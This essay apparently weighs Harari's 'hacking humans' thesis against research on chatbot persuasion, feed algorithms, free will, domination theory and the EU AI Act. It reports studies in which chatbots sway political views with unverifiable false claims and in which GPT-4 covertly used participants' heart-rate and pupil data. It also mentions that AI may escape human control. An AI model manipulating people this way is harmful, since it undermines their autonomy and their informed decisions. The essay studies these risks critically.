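For a while, a debating experiment seemed to show that personal data made a large difference. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant would come to agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human debaters gained no measurable advantage from the same facts.

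To isolate the value of personal data, though, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two versions, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. Their best estimate is still that the personal data raised the odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to settle whether the data helped, and it measured opinions only right after the debate.

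A much larger experiment gives a clearer answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after, on a scale of 0 to 100. A typical version of the chatbot moved them by about 9 points more than a control group. The researchers also measured what made some chatbots more persuasive than others:

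| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained further by its developer | 3.50 |

The personal data included the participant's starting opinion, their written reasons for it and, in some versions, nine demographic and political facts. None of the methods for using this data added more than one point. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

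The figure of 0.43 understates what a chatbot can gain from knowing its user, because even the version without personal data could read what the participant typed. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and some of that advantage may come from responding to what people said. The experiment shows that a file compiled in advance adds little, but this finding doesn't extend to what a chatbot learns during the conversation.

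Experiments with voters suggest the same. Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris, but few changed how they planned to vote. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opponents of a candidate moved by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that about a third of the effect on Americans remained a month later.

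Lin's chatbots were told to tailor their arguments to each participant's stated preferences, so we can't tell from those totals how much the tailoring contributed. But when the chatbots couldn't cite facts, the shift fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland.

Two later studies, both from 2026, show how persuasive a supply of facts can be. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven leading models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared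 for them.

When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

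Opinions are easier to change than behaviour, but AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed the most minds differed from those that collected the most signatures, and presenting many facts worked worst of the eight strategies tested. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

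### What this does to factor D

In Harari's formula, D can mean data about the target or data about people in general, but his definition of hacking requires data about the target. If D means personal data, the ability to hack humans should fall close to zero when D does. However, the chatbots got their skill with words mostly from general data, and they lost little of it when they had no information about the person they were talking to. In the largest experiment, leaving out that information reduced their effect by less than half a point out of about nine.

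So a chatbot can sway people without knowing them, at least on political issues and in short conversations. Much of this is persuasion rather than manipulation, because the chatbot argues openly for a position. The false claims are the exception, since the listener usually can't detect them, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

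The petitions suggest a different use for personal data. If a conversation mainly mobilizes people who already agree, a campaign gains a lot from knowing whom to approach, even if its message is the same for everybody. That knowledge is not the deep understanding of a person that Harari describes.

### A chatbot that can see your pulse

Harari could reply that none of these chatbots had data from the body. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to his scenario in *Sensed but Not Told*. They gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size, and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received the measurements.

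Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive, on a seven-point scale, when it was secretly receiving their data. Over the whole experiment, including conversations after the researchers had told participants about the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it had their data and 26% when it did not. These differences are large, and the secret use of data fits the definition of manipulation better than anything else in this literature.

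But when the researchers took away the data, they also took away the chatbot's instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. With both in place, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might be more persuasive even without the measurements. Giving the chatbot the same instructions and a stranger's heartbeat would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that with more than 24 people, the result is a reason to take Harari's biometric scenario seriously, but weak evidence that the body's signals made the chatbot more persuasive.

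### Steering through the feed

Outside the laboratory, software influences people more by choosing what they see than by arguing with them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one spent more time on the site, and their views on several current issues became more conservative. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

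Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

This experiment is better evidence for Harari than the two headlines, because it compares what people came to think with what they would otherwise have thought. But it doesn't show that knowing about each person caused the shift. The algorithm used personal data to rank posts, but it also gave conservative posts more prominence, and a feed that did the same for everyone might have had a similar effect. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone intended the shift. Carroll and colleagues point out that software rewarded for getting people's attention can have an incentive to change them without its designers wanting that.

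### Is Harari repeating the sales pitch?

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that critics of technology companies believe too much of the companies' advertising, and that the supposed power to control minds is largely a boast made to sell ads. He thinks the companies' real power is to find people who are already interested, such as someone shopping for a fridge, and to use their monopolies to limit what everyone sees. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2021) uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes such boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. Harari's claim that companies will soon know everyone's deepest fears and how to exploit them fits that description well.

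The evidence on personal data mostly favours Doctorow. Tailoring messages to individuals adds little in the largest test, and the petition experiment fits his view that finding sympathetic people matters more than converting others. But he would be wrong to conclude that machines can't change minds, because the chatbot results suggest they can. Those results come largely from universities and Britain's AI Security Institute, which don't sell advertising.

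Harari's defenders can also say that small effects add up. If a campaign reaches ten million people and changes the decision of one in a thousand, it has changed 10,000 decisions. This is a good reason to worry about mass persuasion, but it doesn't support the claim about hacking. If a campaign fails with 999 people out of a thousand, its organizers don't understand those people better than the people understand themselves.

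Long relationships with chatbots are a better argument for Harari. Nearly all the experiments used one or a few short conversations, often with people paid to take part, whereas many users talk to the same chatbot for months. A chatbot that remembers those conversations could try different approaches on one person and keep the ones that work. It would then have a record of what changes that person's mind, which a personality profile lacks. The adversary in the game with two squares learned from each player's choices in a similar way. None of these experiments tested this. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that otherwise fades, or the user might learn the chatbot's habits and stop being swayed by them.

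## What would follow for free will, autonomy and democracy

Suppose a system could steer people reliably. Harari thinks the damage would go beyond the votes and purchases it changed, because it would discredit the belief on which liberal societies rest. His 2018 Guardian essay makes the argument, which has five steps:

1. Liberal societies treat people's own choices as the final authority: the voter knows best, and the customer is always right.
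2. These choices have authority because people make them with free will.
3. Free will is a myth, since nobody chooses their desires.
4. The myth did little harm until governments and companies could hack people.
5. Now it is dangerous, because those who believe in it are the easiest to manipulate.

The argument's first step describes liberal slogans better than liberal institutions. Constitutions stop majorities from abolishing other people's rights, and consumer law lets customers cancel some contracts they regret. Elections also exist to let people remove rulers who treat them badly, and that purpose doesn't depend on voters knowing best.

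### Does liberalism need free will?

The biologist Jerry Coyne agrees with Harari that libertarian free will is a myth, but denies that liberalism depends on it. In *Is belief in free will dangerous?*, a 2018 post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he describes liberalism as a set of guidelines that trial and error has shown to create good societies. Even "a nation of strict determinists" could support it because they liked the results. Many liberal rights also protect interests that have nothing to do with free will, such as the interest in not being tortured.

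In *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology*, the philosopher Zangwill accepts that rights rest on free will and argues that people have it. He objects to a passage in *Sapiens* that attributes human behaviour to hormones, genes and synapses "rather than" free will, because the activity of genes and synapses might be what free will consists of. He thinks people act freely when they work out what they have reason to do and then do it. As evidence that people reason this way, he notes that they try to be consistent and feel uncomfortable when they hold conflicting thoughts, a discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance.

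Dissonance is modest evidence that people can act for reasons, because they often relieve the discomfort by inventing an excuse. But Zangwill only has to show that they can, not that they usually do. He is less convincing on why this ability gives them rights, which he mostly assumes.

Either reply would block Harari's argument, but Coyne's makes the case for liberalism depend on its results. That case would weaken as soon as another system got better results, and Harari thinks AI may give dictatorships that advantage.

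### Desires that nobody chose

Harari argues against free will by saying that people don't decide to be introverted or gay, and that their genes, family and culture shape whom they marry and how they vote. This is a strong objection to libertarian free will, but compatibilists can accept all of it and deny that it rules out free will. A pianist didn't choose to love music, and perhaps she loves it because of her mother's record collection. If she practises because she loves it, and is glad to love it, an uncaused desire wouldn't make her any freer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted such people with an addict whose desire for a drug also has causes, but who takes it while wishing he didn't want it.

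Coyne dismisses compatibilism as "semantic tricks" and says most people use "free will" in the libertarian sense. He may be right about how people use the term, but Harari's argument works only if it means the same thing throughout. If it means an uncaused choice, science may well count against it, but it's hard to see why a vote would need it. A vote plausibly does need people to act on their own reasons, but showing that choices have causes doesn't refute free will in that sense.

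### Are believers easier to manipulate?

Coyne thinks the main danger of believing in free will is that societies use it to justify harsh retribution, saying that the criminal could have chosen otherwise. If he is right, this belief was doing harm long before computers existed.

Harari told Thompson that people who believe in free will are the easiest to manipulate "because they think they cannot be manipulated". The nearest thing to support comes from the psychologist John Bargh, whom a reader quotes in a comment under Coyne's post. Bargh cites research suggesting that people worry little about advertising and propaganda because they feel in control of their judgments. He expects they would take more care if they believed less strongly in free will. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the research, as he describes it, doesn't compare people who believe in free will with people who don't.

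*Determined to conform* (Alquist, Ainsworth and Baumeister, 2013) did compare them, and its results suggest the opposite. People who believed more strongly in free will said they conformed less, and in an experiment, people conformed more after the researchers had undermined their belief. The self-reports prove little, since Harari would expect believers to think of themselves as independent. The experiment would be better evidence, but Smith repeated it with 129 participants in *Determined To Conform?* (2025) and found no effect, according to the entry *Determined to conform* in FORRT's database of replications. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* reports a similar failure. Reading a text against free will weakened participants' belief in it but didn't change how much they slowed down after making a mistake.

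So there is no good evidence that believers in free will are easier or harder to manipulate than other people. Harari also conflates believing in free will with believing that one is hard to manipulate. Someone can believe in free will and still be wary of con men, and a determinist may think he is too clever to be fooled. If overconfidence makes people vulnerable, they can become less confident without deciding whether free will exists. Coyne calls Harari's fear "farfetched", which is too strong for a claim that hasn't been tested.

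### What hacking could take away

If no choice was ever free, hacking people cannot take away their freedom. Harari therefore has to name something else they would lose, and his best answer is autonomy.

Suppose an elderly man sells his house. In one version, his daughter persuades him by showing him the repair bills. In another, a fraudster who knows that he gets anxious in the evenings rings him every night with invented stories about burglars. Both sales have causes, and both persuaders used what they knew about him. But the man would still approve of the first sale if he learned how his daughter had persuaded him, whereas he would feel cheated if he learned what the fraudster had done. Even if everything has a cause, manipulation damages his ability to govern his life by reasons and values that he would accept on reflection.

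Harari sometimes talks this way himself. At Stanford he said that decisions by algorithms nobody understands undermine "our autonomy and our authority". But this is a compatibilist answer, so to use it he must admit that people had a kind of freedom worth protecting all along. It also means that being well understood does not in itself harm a person, just as a man is not harmed when his wife always knows what he will order for dinner.

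The case is harder if a system changes a man's values so thoroughly that he approves of the change. Harari warns in his Guardian essay that hackers might "reengineer your feelings". The man's approval on reflection would then not show that he was autonomous, because the manipulation had produced it. One reply is that autonomy also requires him to have acquired his values in a way that let him question them. But parents give children values before the children can question anything, so it is difficult to distinguish upbringing from manipulation.

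### An antivirus for the brain

The philosopher Fay Niker thinks the word "hacking" is part of the problem. In Justice Everywhere's *"Hackable" Humans and the Need for Philosophy*, she discusses an interview in which Harari says "we need an antivirus for the brain". Hacking a computer means getting into it without permission. Applied to people, the metaphor suggests that each person is an isolated individual who would be rational and autonomous if outsiders were kept out. But this is the Enlightenment picture of the person that Harari tells everyone to abandon.

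Niker also asks whom Harari is arguing against. In the interview, he blames the present crisis partly on people who take eighteenth-century ideas for granted, but philosophers have been revising those ideas for decades, in work on the limits of rationality, the ethics of manipulation and the ways autonomy depends on other people. She would rather start from the fact that humans are social, and study how their surroundings and relationships shape what they can do.

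Niker argues last that people were always open to this kind of influence. But some companies and governments now have the knowledge and the means to exploit this openness on a large scale. "We are now hackable animals" is therefore a claim about power, not human nature. Niker allows that the metaphor has some short-term value for raising the alarm about power, but thinks the crisis it describes is political rather than philosophical.

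Harari could reply that an antivirus doesn't presuppose an isolated self, since the immune system also defends a body that depends on food, air and bacteria from outside. But the metaphor still makes the individual responsible for defence. In recent lectures he comes closer to Niker's view, saying that people have always thought in words that came partly from others. Yet he also urges listeners to ask what they are beyond the words, which directs them back to an inner self.

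### Dictatorships, colonies and delegated decisions

Harari's political forecasts also depend more on power than on insight into people. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. The Soviet Union sent information to the centre, which could not process it fast enough, while the United States spread the work among many people and institutions. AI may reverse the advantage, because machine learning improves with more data. A state that puts all the information about a billion people into one database will get better algorithms than a state with partial records on a million.

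But data about citizens doesn't fix the other great weakness of dictatorships: nobody dares to tell the ruler he is wrong. Harari gives this more weight in *Nexus*. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, notes that totalitarian systems lack ways to correct their mistakes, and that AI is hard for anyone to control: "You can't send an AI to the gulag." In 2018 Harari had expected that AI would "probably always obey its human masters".

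Existing surveillance in the West Bank and Iran shows that a state can repress people without understanding them better than they understand themselves. In a 2018 essay, Harari calls Israel's monitoring of Palestinians in the West Bank a working prototype of total surveillance. In October 2017, Israeli forces arrested a Palestinian labourer because Facebook's software had mistranslated his "Good morning" as "Hurt them", and released him once they realised the mistake. In Iran, according to Australian Book Review, a face-recognition system texts warnings to women who aren't wearing headscarves in their cars, before any human has checked.

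Harari also fears that poorer countries will become "data colonies". At Stanford he compared them with India and Egypt, which sent cotton to Britain and bought it back as shirts. Today data from Brazil and Indonesia goes to California or eastern China and returns as finished technology. The comparison is imperfect because Brazil can keep a copy of the data it exports, which India could not do with cotton. But most countries lack the computers and companies to use their data. Fei-Fei Li pointed out that AI research now spreads around the world almost at once. Harari answered that someone in Yemen or Gaza can download a paper but lacks the infrastructure to use it.

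Harari expects people in free societies to hand over decisions willingly to algorithms, which need only be "a bit less terrible than us". He imagines a bank whose AI refuses a loan after weighing 2,517 data points, including the fact that the customer applied on a Monday. The bank's explanation would be true, unlike one a human banker might give, but the customer couldn't follow it. Li replied that experts can learn to explain such decisions, as doctors explain test results.

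The customer needs to know what would change the decision and who can overturn it, and Li is right that he doesn't need all 2,517 weights. People have long trusted doctors and pilots whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and delegating a decision threatens their autonomy mainly when they can't challenge it or take it back. Harari's better argument is that reliance erodes skill. People who always ask Google get worse at finding things out for themselves, and might eventually be unable to take back some of the decisions they have delegated.

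Li objected more broadly that Harari talked as if the world contained only a powerful AI, or a small group using one to hack everyone else. She said that laws, moral codes and international cooperation have mostly prevented the worst uses of earlier technologies, although people have sometimes done great harm with them. Harari partly agrees. He told Davos in 2020 that "technology is never deterministic," noting that fascists, communists and liberals had all used the same industrial machinery. But institutions protect people only if they are independent of whoever controls the technology, and North Korea's are not. Harari also fears that competition between countries will weaken safeguards elsewhere. He argued at Stanford that states will use AI all the time, unlike nuclear weapons, which they can leave in storage.

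### Power that nobody has to use

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) can explain what is wrong here without any claim about reading minds. They hold that a person is unfree if someone else has unaccountable power over his choices, even if that power is never used, as with a slave whose kind master never interferes.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this idea to algorithms, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. This is a weak example, because Pettit counts only more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's options, and the advertisers aren't trying to spoil the surprise.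 A better example is the social network X, which agreed to censor some content at the Turkish government's request before an election. The affected users had no way to hold the company to account.

Hamilton concedes that recent research has eased some fears about algorithms radicalising people, but he thinks the power is objectionable whether or not anyone uses it. The power does have to be real, because a company would not dominate anyone by controlling a feed that had no influence. But the experiment on X's algorithm found an effect on political views, and a company can also hide a post. People also can't easily escape by deleting their accounts. Hamilton points out that Google collects data through email and documents that many need for work, and that those who leave social media still live under the politicians its users elect.

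The republican argument therefore supports much of Harari's political warning but requires far less than his definition of hacking does, because a company can dominate its users even if it understands them badly.

### Harari's remedies

Harari thinks data is the easiest of the three factors in his equation to regulate, though he admits it isn't easy. Anyone can copy data endlessly, and nobody has settled whether a record of someone's DNA belongs to that person, a company or the state. Nationalising data would weaken companies but strengthen governments, which he doesn't trust with it either. Limits on data would help most against surveillance and blackmail, but would do little against persuasive chatbots, which were almost as effective without personal data. Under his equation, a law that halved the data would leave the ability to hack humans unchanged if computing power doubled.

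Harari advises individuals to know themselves better. Socrates and the Buddha said the same, but he argues that "now you have competition" from companies and governments, and that self-knowledge delays them by giving them more to learn. It may help a reader notice why a headline makes him angry, but it won't show him whether the headline is true. Nor would it protect the North Korean with the bracelet, who already knows what he feels.

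Harari would also like an AI "sidekick" that belongs to its users, accompanies them everywhere and learns their weaknesses in order to protect them from manipulation. Thompson asked what would happen if someone else's AI were more powerful. Harari answered that the sidekick would have the advantage of knowing its owner very well. Such an assistant could help by checking facts, since people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when someone was making things up. But it would also hold a very detailed file on its owner, which whoever supplied its updates could exploit. If AI is an agent that may escape human control, as Harari now says, relying on it for protection is also risky.

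The proposals in *Nexus* deal more directly with power. A reader's review on Goodreads lists benevolence (using people's data to help them, not to manipulate them), decentralisation (never letting all information collect in one place) and mutuality. Udayavani's *Yuval Harari warns of data tyrants, data colonialism* reports that Harari explained two-way surveillance in a talk, the idea that if governments watch citizens more closely, they should watch corporations and their officials just as closely.

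Mutuality resembles what Pettit calls "antipower", the ability of weaker parties to hold stronger ones to account. It is the most promising of Harari's remedies because it would help no matter how accurately the system reads people. However, the powerful rarely accept it voluntarily, so others have to force them to.

### What European law already bans

The European Union has taken some steps towards this. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law, lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break the ninth ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New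 AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The ban closest to Harari's concerns covers manipulation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording. An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that:

- materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
- cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and
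- cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

A system can break or comply with this rule whether or not it knows people better than they know themselves. The law protects autonomy without settling whether people have free will.

The ban also leaves a lot out. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone, but that all the conditions must be met and open persuasion remains legal. The official guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial harm, and the effect on each individual has to be significant, so a campaign that shifted a million voters slightly could escape the ban. Political profiling might also affect citizens significantly without harming them in any of these ways. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate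 users, but this covers the design of the site rather than every argument that appears on it.

The AI Act also bans some systems that use biometric data to deduce protected characteristics, including sexual orientation. The ban would cover an algorithm that judged the teenage Harari from his face, but not one that used his Facebook likes. Other data-protection rules restrict that use of likes.

In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging European leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

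At Davos, Harari asked his audience whether they wanted their CEO or their president to know what they really thought of them. European law deals mainly with employers. The EU's AI Act bars employers and schools from using AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It treats other uses of emotion recognition as high-risk, which means it regulates them but doesn't ban them. The Act exempts systems used only for national security.
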